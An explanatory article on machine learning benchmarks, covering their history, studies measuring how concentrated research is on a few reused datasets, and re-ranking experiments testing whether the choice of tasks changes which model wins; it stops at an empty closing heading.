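# The benchmark lottery and the concentration of machine learning research on reused datasets

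## How machine learning came to judge methods by shared test datasets

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Researchers constantly propose new methods, and they mostly decide which of two is better by running both on the same public data and comparing the scores. Such a test is called a benchmark, and it consists of a dataset or simulated task with a fixed scoring rule.

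Complaints about benchmarks are common, and two of them got their best-known statements in 2021. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) argued that research was concentrating on a small number of reused datasets. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) argued that a method can look better than its rivals for reasons other than merit, above all the choice of benchmarks. The two complaints are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

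### What happens in a benchmark comparison

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that computer scientists built in the late 2000s by paying online workers to label what each picture shows. It held 1.3 million images at the time of its 2012 contest (Koch and Peterson, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, 2024). Each team in the contest gets a training set, a large batch of correctly labelled photographs that it can use however it likes. The organisers keep back a test set, which is used only to score models. The finished model labels the test photographs, and the scoring rule compares its labels with the correct ones to produce a single number, such as the share it got wrong. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their score on a benchmark. The best score reported so far is called the state of the art, and a paper that improves on it usually prints its own number in bold.

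In 2012 the winner was AlexNet, a neural network, which is a model made of layers of simple units whose connections are adjusted during training. Its error was more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. Its design was nearly the same as one from 1989. The difference, according to Koch and Peterson, was that AlexNet could train on graphics chips and so could be far larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers compared with the older network's 10,000. Histories of the field usually date the deep learning era from this result, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) accordingly counts 2013 as the first year of the new period.

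The reason for holding the test set back is that a model can memorise its training examples. On new examples memory is no help, so the score there is an estimate of how the model would do on further examples of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this out. If a model f answers n test examples, with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, its empirical error is

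R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty for a single answer: in the simplest case, 0 for a right one and 1 for a wrong one. The quantity of real interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty over the whole population from which the examples came. Three conditions together make the first number a fair estimate of the second. The test data must be independent of the model, so that nobody has trained on them. The examples must be independent draws from one unchanging population. And there must be enough of them, where "enough" depends on how small a difference is at stake. With 10,000 test images and a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone typically moves a score by about 0.3 percentage points, so a lead of 0.1 is hard to tell from luck.

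Even when all three conditions hold, the estimate applies only to the population the dataset was drawn from. A low error on ImageNet is evidence about photographs like ImageNet's. Concluding that a method is better at recognising images in general requires a further assumption, and most of the argument about benchmarks is over whether that assumption is safe.

One response is to test on more things at once. A benchmark suite combines several benchmarks and usually reports an aggregate score, most often the plain average over its tasks. SuperGLUE, a suite for language understanding, has eight tasks, and the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark has 19, from flower photographs to medical images. Dehghani and colleagues point out that averaging favours a model that does well across tasks over one that excels at one task and does poorly at another, regardless of what the user needs. Developers also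 report many separate benchmarks side by side. In the paper accompanying the 2023 launch of its Gemini models, Google covered more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the state of the art on 30, according to *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024).

### Where the practice came from

The term "benchmark" comes from computer hardware, where, according to *More than Marketing?* (2024), benchmarks helped buyers choose from a growing range of machines. Researchers have shared test datasets since at least the early 1960s. According to Orr and Kang, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs had 50 people handwrite the alphabet and the ten digits, put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and used them to test other laboratories' methods for reading handwriting. One method with a published accuracy of 78.4% on hand-printed characters scored 19.6% on the Bell Labs cards. The original data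 may have been easier or the claim inflated, but nobody would have seen the gap without a common dataset. Highleyman offered to mail the cards to anyone who paid for copying and postage, but warned that they made a poor standard. Another researcher, Woody Bledsoe, trained his method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which is probably the first recorded split into training and test data.

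The idea then went mostly unused. The main funder of artificial intelligence research in the United States was DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which at first attached few conditions to its money. One of its first computing directors liked to say "Fund people, not projects!" Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered "patient money" and demonstrations judged by how much they astonished the audience. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the attraction of speech recognition to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". By the late 1980s, confidence had collapsed more widely after heavily advertised commercial systems failed. Researchers call such a slump in funding and interest an "AI winter".

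DARPA's solution was to make claims checkable. Koch and Peterson credit the idea to programme manager Allen Sears in 1985 and the first contest, in 1987, to his colleague Charles Wayne, whereas Orr and Kang credit Wayne with the scheme itself and date it to 1986. The 1987 contest compared two speech recognisers. Carnegie Mellon University's used hand-written rules, while BBN Technologies' used a statistical model of a kind that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and clearly the next, when five more teams took part.

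DARPA's scheme became known as the Common Task Framework. According to teaching slides by the linguist Mark Liberman at the University of Pennsylvania (2020), the organisers first published a detailed definition of the task and a plan for evaluating it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, wrote and published the scoring software. Researchers received training data and a development set for trying things out, while the final test data stayed hidden until periodic public evaluations. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the scheme was a response to Pierce's criticism, and sceptics echoed him when they told Wayne that "you can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure". Researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade, but some were soon testing their own systems every hour, and some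 laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. Koch and Peterson describe the winner as getting the grant, but *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) describes a looser incentive, mentioning only that winners sometimes went on to further grants and contracts.

Researchers in machine learning, then a small separate field, began testing methods on shared datasets in the late 1980s, when a graduate student, David Aha, set up an online repository of datasets that anyone could download. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) identifies the reuse of such datasets as benchmarks as the step that transformed the field. In the 1990s Bell Labs released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that became one of the most famous datasets. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could beat its recommendation system by 10%, and put the entrants' scores on a public leaderboard.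 According to Koch and Peterson, a state-of-the-art result over time replaced theoretical novelty as a requirement for getting a paper into the main conferences, though it did not guarantee acceptance.

DARPA's design included a private test set. Netflix also kept one, but most later benchmarks did not. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statistics prescribed locking test sets in a vault, but practitioners "put them on the internet for everyone to use freely".

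Shared test datasets still have real advantages. They lower the cost of entry, because a rich institution pays once to collect and label the data and everyone else downloads them. The Netflix contest drew more than 50,000 participants from 186 countries. Training a large model is still expensive, as Koch and colleagues note. Shared datasets also let more people compare methods. In an interview with AIhub, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch guessed that perhaps five graduate students might be able to judge a given paper in detail by reading it and its code, whereas a much wider public can see from a score where things stand. Researchers also reach agreement faster, because they don't have to wait for peer review or for theorists to reach a consensus. In a 2011 abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Liberman recalled that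 the evaluations had started as a guard against fraud, and thought that lower barriers and quicker communication might have turned out to matter most. But a score can leave out practical concerns. Netflix paid the winning team in 2009 and never put its solution into service, because the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering.

### The life cycle of a benchmark

Dehghani and colleagues describe five stages that benchmarks pass through as they come into use and fall out of it. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), in which a program must find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, illustrates most of them.

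In the first stage, inception, some benchmarks begin as a by-product of a paper about a new method, when other researchers adopt the paper's test. SQuAD, published in 2016, was a shared task from the outset, with a public leaderboard.

A new benchmark then either catches on or fades. Early citations lead to more citations, and a leaderboard helps by turning the task into a competition. SQuAD caught on, while other benchmarks fade because their area is crowded or their scoring is inconvenient. Luck also plays a part. A test of whether models make verbs agree with their subjects became popular only after researchers used it to show the strengths of one type of neural network over another. Orr and Kang describe a similar process by which datasets become benchmarks. A team picks a dataset for convenience, the team's model becomes well known, and later teams must use the same dataset if they want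 to compare.

While a benchmark is in active use, researchers submit many results and any new best score attracts attention. This stage was short for SQuAD. The benchmark was mature once models reached the human score, and most researchers moved on. Those who stayed were competing over the last hundredths of a percentage point. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. MNIST is also saturated, with the best methods scoring about 99.87%.

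The last stage is renewal, in which the original makers or others release a harder or cleaner version of the dataset. In 2018, SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the passage does not answer, so a model also has to recognise when to abstain.

Dehghani and colleagues built this scheme from examples and attach no durations to it, and the pace varies a lot. ImageNet, for instance, supported steady improvement for nearly a decade. Under the scheme, though, the same method can be received very differently depending on when it arrives. A clever idea that might have made its inventors well known if tested on SQuAD in 2016 could, a few years later, have brought only a small gain in accuracy that few people would notice. Dehghani and colleagues call benchmarks "stateful" for this reason, and they count timing as part of the lottery.

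### Concentration and the lottery

Concentration means that a small number of datasets account for most of the use in a research community. Anyone with a good record of papers and the datasets used in them can check for it by counting, as Koch and colleagues did. The benchmark lottery is the claim that factors other than a method's merit, above all the choice of benchmark, decide whether people see it as better. Researchers can check this by ranking the same models on different benchmarks to see whether the order changes, as Dehghani and colleagues did.

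Concentration and the benchmark lottery can each exist without the other. Suppose that everyone in image recognition used only ImageNet, but a hundred other image datasets would have ranked the methods in the same order. Concentration would be total, yet it would not have changed which methods won. Now suppose that a field spreads its work evenly over fifty datasets and a different method wins on each. That field has no concentration, but a method's reputation depends heavily on which of the fifty its inventors happened to choose or deliberately chose. Concentration does the most damage to comparisons when the lottery also exists, because a few datasets then determine the winners for everybody. The counts measure exposure to a risk, and Koch said in the AIhub interview that they cannot be used to determine whether scientific progress has actually suffered.

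The word "lottery" follows Sara Hooker's 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery," about research ideas that win because they suit the available hardware and software.

The lottery metaphor can mislead. If one method is better on photographs and another on medical scans, a ranking that changes with the dataset may reflect a real difference in strengths rather than luck. Luck plays a part when the community chooses benchmarks that have little to do with what anyone wants the methods for, and people then treat the results as a judgment of the methods in general. Later writers have also made the claim more specific. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that the field should value ideas over leaderboard gains, takes the lottery to mean that superiority often depends more on the test set than on the method's own properties. This claim compares the size of two influences, so it needs more evidence than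 the fact that rankings sometimes change.

Dehghani and colleagues also argue that a type of model that wins early attracts follow-up work and tuning, which improve it, so an early lead that was an accident of the first benchmarks could become a real advantage. This is the hardest part of the claim to test, because it depends on what would have happened if the same money, computing power and talent had gone into a different type of model.

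## Counting studies of which datasets get used

Koch and colleagues tracked which papers used which datasets with data from Papers With Code, a website that linked machine learning papers to their code, datasets and scores. They describe their study as the first quantitative analysis of benchmarking across the whole field. Their yearly figures run from 2015 to 2020, so they predate today's chatbots. Several later studies cover the years since, with different definitions of "use".

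### The Papers With Code record

Researchers at Facebook AI Research created the site, but volunteers supplied much of its content. Anyone could add a task or a result as long as the paper was public. Software then searched online preprints by keyword for more papers on the same task or more uses of the same dataset. On 16 June 2021 Koch and colleagues downloaded all of the site's data, which covered 4,384 datasets and 60,647 associated papers. About 3,760 datasets had fewer than five papers each, while eight had more than 500, among them ImageNet, MNIST, SQuAD and COCO, a collection of labelled photographs of everyday scenes.

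The keyword search could wrongly count a paper as using a dataset merely because the dataset's name appeared in it several times. The team therefore dropped every use in which the paper and the dataset had no task in common, a task being a type of problem such as sentiment analysis or face recognition. Some of the most popular datasets, including ImageNet and MNIST, had no task labels, so two team members went through the papers that had introduced the 90 most used unlabelled datasets and assigned tasks by hand. They left out the other 550 unlabelled datasets, which made up about a tenth of all use.

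The site arranged its tasks in a hierarchy, and the team kept only the broader "parent" tasks to avoid counting the same use twice. They also dropped the half of these with the fewest papers (34 or fewer), because the study's measures are unreliable in small samples. This left 133 tasks. The study asked three questions, each with its own sample.

| Question | Datasets | Uses | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
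| How concentrated is each task on certain datasets? | 2,063 | 49,008 | 26,691 |
| How often does a task borrow datasets from other tasks? | 960 | 33,034 | 20,747 |
| Which institutions made the datasets? | 1,933 | 43,140 | 26,535 |

Uses outnumber papers because many papers test on several datasets. The second sample is smaller because the team could identify a dataset's original task only if a paper had introduced the dataset.

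Koch and colleagues looked up all 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 58.9% of them on the site. Those papers had received 89.3% of the citations, so the missing ones were mostly rarely cited. Coverage rose from 38.9% for 2015 to 68.8% for 2020. This check does not show whether the site listed every dataset that a covered paper used, and a separate test suggests large gaps of that kind. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) picked 20 datasets at random, read 365 of the papers that cited them, and estimated that the site held only about a third of the state-of-the-art results. If volunteers entered results for famous datasets more quickly, the site would look more concentrated than the field was.

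### Concentration within tasks

To put a number on concentration, Koch and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Suppose a task has n datasets and papers used dataset i a total of xᵢ times. Then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σⱼ xⱼ)

The Gini coefficient of dataset use is the average gap in use between two datasets, divided by twice the average use. It is 0 when papers use every dataset equally often.

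For example, if papers used a task's four datasets 70, 20, 5 and 5 times, the gaps between the six pairs are 50, 65, 65, 15, 15 and 0, which add up to 210. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the top of the fraction is 420. The bottom is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800, so G is 0.525. This understates the inequality, because with four datasets the formula cannot go above 0.75 even if one dataset accounts for all the use. Multiplying by n/(n − 1), here 4/3, corrects this and gives 0.70. The team used the corrected version and left out any task with fewer than ten papers in a given year.

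By 2020 the median task had a Gini of 0.60. For comparison, the team quotes World Bank income Ginis of about 0.25 for Slovenia, 0.41 for the United States and 0.63 for South Africa.

The rise in the median Gini proves little by itself, because the site was growing and the tasks were getting older, and either could change a task's Gini. The team therefore fitted a regression that predicts a task's Gini in each year from the year, the task's size and age, and its category (computer vision, language, or general methods), with a separate baseline for every task. With size and age held at their averages, the predicted Gini rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

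Language tasks showed almost no rise in G. In the fitted equation, each year multiplies the ratio G/(1 − G) by about 1.10 for the reference group of tasks. Language tasks have a further factor of 0.92, which brings the yearly multiplier down to about 1.01. Koch and colleagues warn that this is the one result that depends on how they set up the model. In every version, G either rose more slowly for language than elsewhere or fell, but the difference lost statistical significance when they put the smaller parent tasks back in. They suggest that language communities may be more coherent because they are larger, or that text may be easier to collect and label than images, but they leave the question open.

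The Gini also depends on which tasks are included. Over all years together, the median was 0.72 for the 133 large tasks, 0.65 for all 269 parent tasks, and 0.48 once the team added the narrow child tasks, whose median size was seven papers. The team advises against reading much into the last figure. The upward trend in concentration held across all these sets of tasks, and also when the team switched to an evenness index that ecologists use for species diversity. The index divides the entropy of the observed distribution by the highest entropy possible with that number of datasets, so 1 means perfectly equal use. The 70, 20, 5, 5 example scores 0.63, and the median task scored 0.69.

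Ott and colleagues used a July 2022 copy of the same site and found that papers were even more concentrated. The top 10% of language datasets had as many papers as the other 90% combined, and the top 5% of computer vision datasets had as many as the other 95%. This is partly because older datasets have had longer to collect papers. Among datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the top 22% in language and the top 21% in computer vision had as many papers as the rest.

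### Borrowed datasets

Researchers often use a dataset designed for one task to test models on another. ImageNet, for example, was built for recognising and locating objects, but researchers working on image generation also use it. Koch and colleagues measured this borrowing by the share of a task's dataset use that goes to datasets from other tasks, and by the share of the distinct datasets used in a task that were made for it.

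In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets had been made specifically for that task, but 57.8% of dataset use went to datasets borrowed from other tasks. Among the applied fields, computer vision borrowed most, with a median of 71.9% of use, and natural language processing borrowed least, with 27.4%. The team could not tell whether borrowing was increasing, because too many tasks had nothing to count when the data were split by year.

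Image generation was an extreme case. Only 7.49% of its papers used datasets made for generating images, and only one of its most popular datasets, a set of faces, was made for that purpose.

The team notes that sharing datasets across tasks has been central to progress in methods, and they do not treat borrowing as a fault. They worry more that a dataset suited to one problem may represent another badly. Researchers sometimes add new annotations to an old dataset and sometimes import it unchanged. Importing it unchanged seems more likely to produce a poor fit, but the site's records do not separate the two practices, so the 57.8% cannot be read as a rate of misuse.

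### Who makes the datasets

For the third question, the team credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it, using affiliations from the Microsoft Academic Graph database. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses. The Gini coefficient across institutions had passed 0.80 in recent years.

When Koch and colleagues dropped the rule about shared task labels, the sample grew to 78,289 uses, and nine institutions accounted for half of them, led by Princeton, Stanford and Microsoft. In this sample, the Gini coefficient across individual datasets rose from 0.31 in 2011 to 0.86 in 2020. The 2011 value is uncertain because the site held few papers from before 2015. The 2020 value is higher than the 0.60 for the median task partly because it pools the whole field, so differences in size between tasks also count as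 inequality between datasets.

Crediting each dataset to its last author's institution makes a university's standing depend heavily on one or two popular datasets. A single dataset with thousands of uses can put a university among the twelve institutions. Still, well-known institutions do seem to have an advantage. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones and found that half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. They also found dedicated leaderboards for 35% of the popular datasets and none of the unpopular ones. The comparison covers only 40 datasets and is not an experiment, so it cannot separate the effect of a famous name from the effect of a better dataset.

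Koch and colleagues call the pattern a "Matthew effect", sociologists' term for the rich getting richer. A good score on a famous dataset earns a researcher credibility, even when a less famous one would suit the problem better. This attracts other researchers to the dataset, and the institution behind it gains influence over what the field works on. The evidence fits this account, but Koch and colleagues say they did not test the influence on research agendas.

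Newer figures on who makes benchmarks are available for particular fields. *InclusionMed* (2026) surveyed 388 medical benchmarks, 370 of them released in 2025 or 2026, and found that the first listed institution was in the United States for 37.11% and in China for 31.96%. These percentages are shares of benchmarks released, so they don't show how many researchers used them.

### Counts from after 2020

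Nobody can update the 2021 study from the same source. Meta retired Papers With Code in July 2025, according to *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), a page from CodeSOTA, a site that hopes to replace it. Coursera reports that the old address now leads to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, and that the surviving archives end in July 2025. In 2026 Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, announced that he was reviving the site, with AI agents reading the papers and building the leaderboards while he checked the results. He had started with high-impact papers he already knew to be state of the art, which is sensible for a leaderboard, but a Gini coefficient calculated from that collection would mostly reflect his selection.

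The broadest recent count comes from *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, to extract the datasets used in each of 104,482 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of papers using ImageNet peaked in 2022. From 2023, the number using three tests for language models rose sharply: MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and MATH (competition mathematics). Papers that introduce or study benchmarks and datasets rose from 10.07% of the total in 2022 to 18.16% in 2025, though the 2025 data were incomplete.

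So the datasets that dominated the 2021 study were already giving way soon after it came out. Xue and colleagues plot only a few representative datasets and give no Gini coefficient, so their figures don't show whether concentration itself rose or fell. Researchers may have moved from one set of dominant datasets to another, or spread out over more of them. The labels also depend on a language model having read each paper correctly, which the team lists as a limitation.

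A smaller count covers the companies that build language models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 official reports that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba published between January 2022 and November 2025. It found 190 benchmarks that appeared in at least one report. That is about three times as many benchmarks as reports, which suggests that developers report a wide variety. But the team was studying saturation and kept only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports, so it had no need to publish how use was spread across the 190.

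*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared database of published evaluation results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Its contents depend on what contributors upload, and whole leaderboards enter at once, so it is weak evidence of which benchmarks researchers choose. It also exposes a problem for every count in this area, because results counted as uses of the same dataset may not be comparable. For example, different teams have reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, because they used different testing software.

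The most direct successor to the 2021 method comes from neuromorphic engineering, a small specialty that builds sensors and chips modelled on the nervous system, such as cameras whose pixels register only changes in brightness. In *LAND*, Cohen and Marcireau (2026) catalogued 423 datasets from this field. For each year, they calculated the Gini coefficient of new citations to datasets at least a year old. It rose quickly once there were several datasets to choose from, then slowly, and reached its highest value yet, 0.65, in 2025. The median paper cited one dataset.

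This 0.65 is not directly comparable with the 0.60 for the median task in 2020, so the similar values don't show that the two fields are about equally concentrated. Koch and colleagues included only datasets that papers in the task had used. Cohen and Marcireau included every dataset that was old enough, whether or not it was cited that year, and adding zeros raises a Gini. If the task with 70, 20, 5 and 5 uses also had a fifth dataset that nobody used, its corrected Gini would rise from 0.70 to 0.775, even though researchers used the same datasets as before.

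Citations are also an imperfect measure of use. Cohen and Marcireau acknowledge that researchers may cite a dataset's paper without having used the data, though they think a citation still shows that the dataset played some part in the research. But in the sample that Ott and colleagues read, only a small fraction of the papers citing a benchmark reported any result on it. Downloads are an imperfect measure too. *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) estimates that 83% of the datasets on Hugging Face, and 87% of those on the research archive Zenodo, had fewer than a hundred downloads in 2024. Many of these datasets were probably never meant as benchmarks, so the estimate reflects file sharing more than benchmarking.

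### Benchmark authority

The highest recent figure comes from *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025), which measured whether the making of models and the making of tests were spreading out together, rather than use. For models, it used 418 releases up to February 2025 from a Stanford catalogue. No year before 2021 had more than two new model makers, but 2023 had 95. The most prolific maker accounted for only about 17% of the models.

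For tests they used a public registry of 248 language model benchmarks kept by the company Evidently AI, and gave each benchmark an influence score:

a = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

The stars are the bookmarks that users give a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The team then divided each benchmark's score equally among its authors' institutions and added up each institution's shares to get its "authority". A benchmark with 999 citations and 99 stars scores about 8.1 with natural logarithms, so four institutions behind it would get about 2 each. With ten times the citations, it would score about 10.4. Because the score uses logarithms, an institution gains more from making a second modest benchmark than from making its first one ten times as popular. Authority is therefore closer to a count of the benchmarks an institution has made than to a measure of how much people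 use them.

By this measure, the top of 424 institutions held about 31% of all authority, the top three held about 49%, and the Gini coefficient was roughly 0.89. The team concluded that influence over evaluation is more concentrated than model-making.

The direction of that finding is plausible, but the numbers behind it are inconsistent. The paper gives a Gini of 0.89 across institutions and 0.889 for the number of benchmarks per country, but a table of robustness checks starts from a baseline of 0.675, which falls to between 0.578 and 0.648 after adjustments for a benchmark's age. The paper's other measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), adds up the squares of everyone's shares and has a similar problem. An institution with a 31% share contributes 0.096 by itself, yet the paper gives a total of 0.042 in one place and 0.020 in another. These figures must describe different groupings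 of the data. It seems safe to conclude that authority is unequal, but not that its Gini is 0.89.

The institution data are partly guesswork. The team asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for each author's main institution and country, giving it the paper's title and year. A wrong answer credits the wrong institution, and the team calls its measures "indicative rather than definitive". The registry also leaves out benchmarks without open code and data, and the team expects it to favour English-language projects.

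The study is even weaker as evidence of a trend. Cebrian and colleagues estimate that benchmark concentration fell by about 14% a year, but the uncertainty is wide enough to include no change, and they conclude that concentration has been broadly stable. Their list of the most authoritative benchmarks also overlaps little with what evaluators run. Only three of its top 20, MMLU, GSM8K and MATH, were also among the core tests of HELM, a large evaluation suite from Stanford.

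### A simulation of how concentration arises

To look for causes, Cebrian and colleagues wrote a small simulation. At each step one evaluator arrives. With probability γ (gamma) she publishes a new benchmark. Otherwise she picks an existing one, and the chance that she picks benchmark i is proportional to

Aᵢ^1.5 × exp(−β Oᵢ)

Here A is the benchmark's accumulated authority, and O is its "over-fit debt", which represents the suspicion that researchers have tuned their models to it. Each use adds one to both, and the debt slowly shrinks while the benchmark is not in use. Because the exponent is above 1, a benchmark with twice the authority of another attracts about 2.8 times as many evaluators, other things being equal. The parameter β (beta) sets how strongly suspicion deters evaluators. The team ran 10,000 steps for each combination of β and γ and recorded the HHI at the end. The task with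 70, 20, 5 and 5 uses has an HHI of 0.535, and a field with a single benchmark has an HHI of 1.

With practically no new benchmarks, one existing benchmark dominated almost completely, however strong the penalty for overfitting. Once γ reached about one in 10,000, the HHI fell below 0.2 and stayed there. Raising the penalty barely changed this threshold. In this model, the arrival of new benchmarks matters much more than reluctance to reuse old ones.

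The abstract adds a third result, that rapid inflows of new benchmarks can temporarily make it harder to coordinate evaluation, but the simulation runs do not demonstrate it. The simulation has no measure of coordination, and the team reports only the HHI. The result is still a reasonable guess, since evaluators who scatter across many new tests have fewer scores in common.

At γ = 1/10,000, a run of 10,000 steps adds about one new benchmark on average, and an HHI below 0.2 requires at least six benchmarks. The outcome must therefore depend heavily on how many benchmarks the run starts with, so it would be a mistake to apply the tipping point to a real field.

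The choice of measure also affects how concentrated use appears. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the market for openly downloadable models, explains that the HHI emphasises the leaders while the Gini reflects equality across all participants. If five benchmarks share all the use equally and 400 others go unused, the HHI is 0.2, which the simulation would count as low concentration, but the Gini is about 0.99. New benchmarks can therefore end a monopoly and still leave use extremely unequal. That may be roughly what has happened. Benchmark papers are approaching a fifth of the conference literature, and in the 2021 data researchers were already making many new datasets that few others used.

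### When concentration is healthy

Koch and colleagues give two reasons to expect, and even want, some concentration. A benchmark needs a lot of attention before researchers can tell whether it is valid and before a community will accept it as a measure of progress. Some datasets are also too expensive for most researchers to build, or need data that few institutions hold, such as anonymised medical records or the logs of self-driving cars. Ott and colleagues add that fewer, better-checked benchmarks, each covering several abilities, might be preferable to the many that hardly anyone uses.

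A Gini coefficient cannot distinguish these cases from the bad ones. If 70 of 100 papers in one field use the same dataset because it is the best available, and 70 of 100 in another field use the same dataset because reviewers expect it, the two fields get identical scores as long as the remaining papers divide in the same way. A moderate Gini also doesn't mean that results are comparable. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) audited 152 papers on models for satellite and similar data and found a Gini of 0.51, although most of the papers share no common core of tests.

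One possible harm of heavy reuse is that popular benchmarks saturate sooner. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation. More-cited benchmarks tended to be more saturated, mostly because they were older. After adjusting for age, saturation had a correlation of 0.22 with citations, which was not statistically significant, and 0.05 with appearances in developers' reports. With only 60 benchmarks, the study could have missed a modest effect of popularity, but it found no evidence of a large one.

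Other harms depend on what the dominant datasets contain, so finding them requires reading as well as counting. Face recognition was the most troubling case in the 2021 study. Research in that field relied on a handful of datasets, many with serious racial and gender biases, while police were already using the technology. Of the eight datasets the team charted, two had since been withdrawn by their makers, including MS-Celeb-1M after a privacy controversy. Corporations, the US military or the Chinese government had fully funded four of the eight, which together accounted for about a third of all use.

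Koch and colleagues welcomed a new track for dataset papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, because it rewards work that researchers tend to undervalue. But they doubted that such rewards would be enough to change whose datasets people use, since the popular ones came from so few well-resourced institutions. They recommended substantial funding for people at poorer institutions to build good datasets.

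## Re-ranking experiments on whether the choice of tasks changes the winner

Dehghani and colleagues tested the lottery claim on four established suites by re-ranking the models on only some of each suite's tasks. Such a test needs only each model's score on each task.

### A worked example

Suppose that three methods, A, B and C, have these scores on a suite of four tasks.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Average without task 1 |
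|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 75 | 70.0 |
| B | 70 | 86 | 76 | 64 | 74 | 75.3 |
| C | 78 | 74 | 73 | 67 | 73 | 71.3 |

Averaged over all tasks, the methods rank A, B, C. Without task 1, they rank B, C, A, so the winner drops to last place.

Kendall rank correlation puts a number on the difference between two rankings. Take every pair of methods and check whether the two rankings put them in the same order. Then

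τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

Here B is ahead of C in both rankings, but A switches places with both B and C, so the correlation τ is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. The share of pairs that switch is always (1 − τ)/2, which is easier to picture than τ. A correlation of 0.60 means that one pair in five switched.

### The four suites

The main evidence came from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks. The team took scores for more than 55 models, most of them variants of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. The variants differed in details such as how the network normalises its internal signals. For every combination of tasks, the team averaged each model's scores, ranked the models and recorded the top of the list. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 different orders for the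 top three and for the top five.

The six winners are more informative than the 60 orders. Swapping second and third place is enough to make a new order, and 55 models can fill the top three places in 157,410 ways, so nearly any disturbance will produce many distinct lists. In a closer comparison of a handful of designs, four of them each ranked first on some combinations of tasks. But three others (lightweight convolutions, dynamic convolutions and transparent attention) never reached the top five in any of the combinations that the paper shows. Dehghani and colleagues concluded that suites do quite well at filtering out designs that are poor at most tasks. On this evidence, the choice of tasks mainly affects which of the good models wins.

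Results on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) were similar. Its 19 tasks fall into three groups: ordinary photographs, specialised images from satellites and medical equipment, and "structured" tasks such as counting objects or judging distances, mostly in simulated scenes. The team compared 32 models. Rankings on single tasks had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.60 with the ranking on the full score, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. Each of the three groups had a different winner. Twelve models came first on at least one task, and 20 came first on at least one of the 171 possible pairs of tasks.

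Long Range Arena compares eleven versions of the transformer built to handle long inputs efficiently. The re-ranking covered five of its tasks. The model BigBird had the best overall score without winning any of the five. In the 26 combinations of tasks that the paper lists, BigBird came first nine times, and six other models came first at least once.

The last suite, RL Unplugged, is for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from a fixed log of past behaviour. The team compared seven methods on 46 Atari games and nine simulated control tasks. Even the choice between the mean and the median score changed the ranking of the methods. On a few games, such as Atlantis, programs score many times higher than people, and those games dominate the mean, so many researchers now report the median.

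| Suite | Models | Tasks | Average correlation of one task with the full score | Pairs that switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | over 55 | 8 | 0.65 | 18% |
| VTAB | 32 | 19 | 0.60 | 20% |
| RL Unplugged, Atari | 7 | 46 | 0.49 | 25% |
| RL Unplugged, control | 7 | 9 | 0.54 | 23% |

Seven methods make only 21 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes the correlation by almost 0.1. The last two rows are therefore less precise than they look.

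The experiments may exaggerate the lottery because they include rankings based on only one or two tasks. Such rankings are bound to be less stable than one based on eight, and nobody would judge general language ability on one task. The experiments may also understate the lottery because every combination came from a suite that somebody had already chosen. Rankings on the tasks that its designers left out might have differed more.

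### Rules for combining scores

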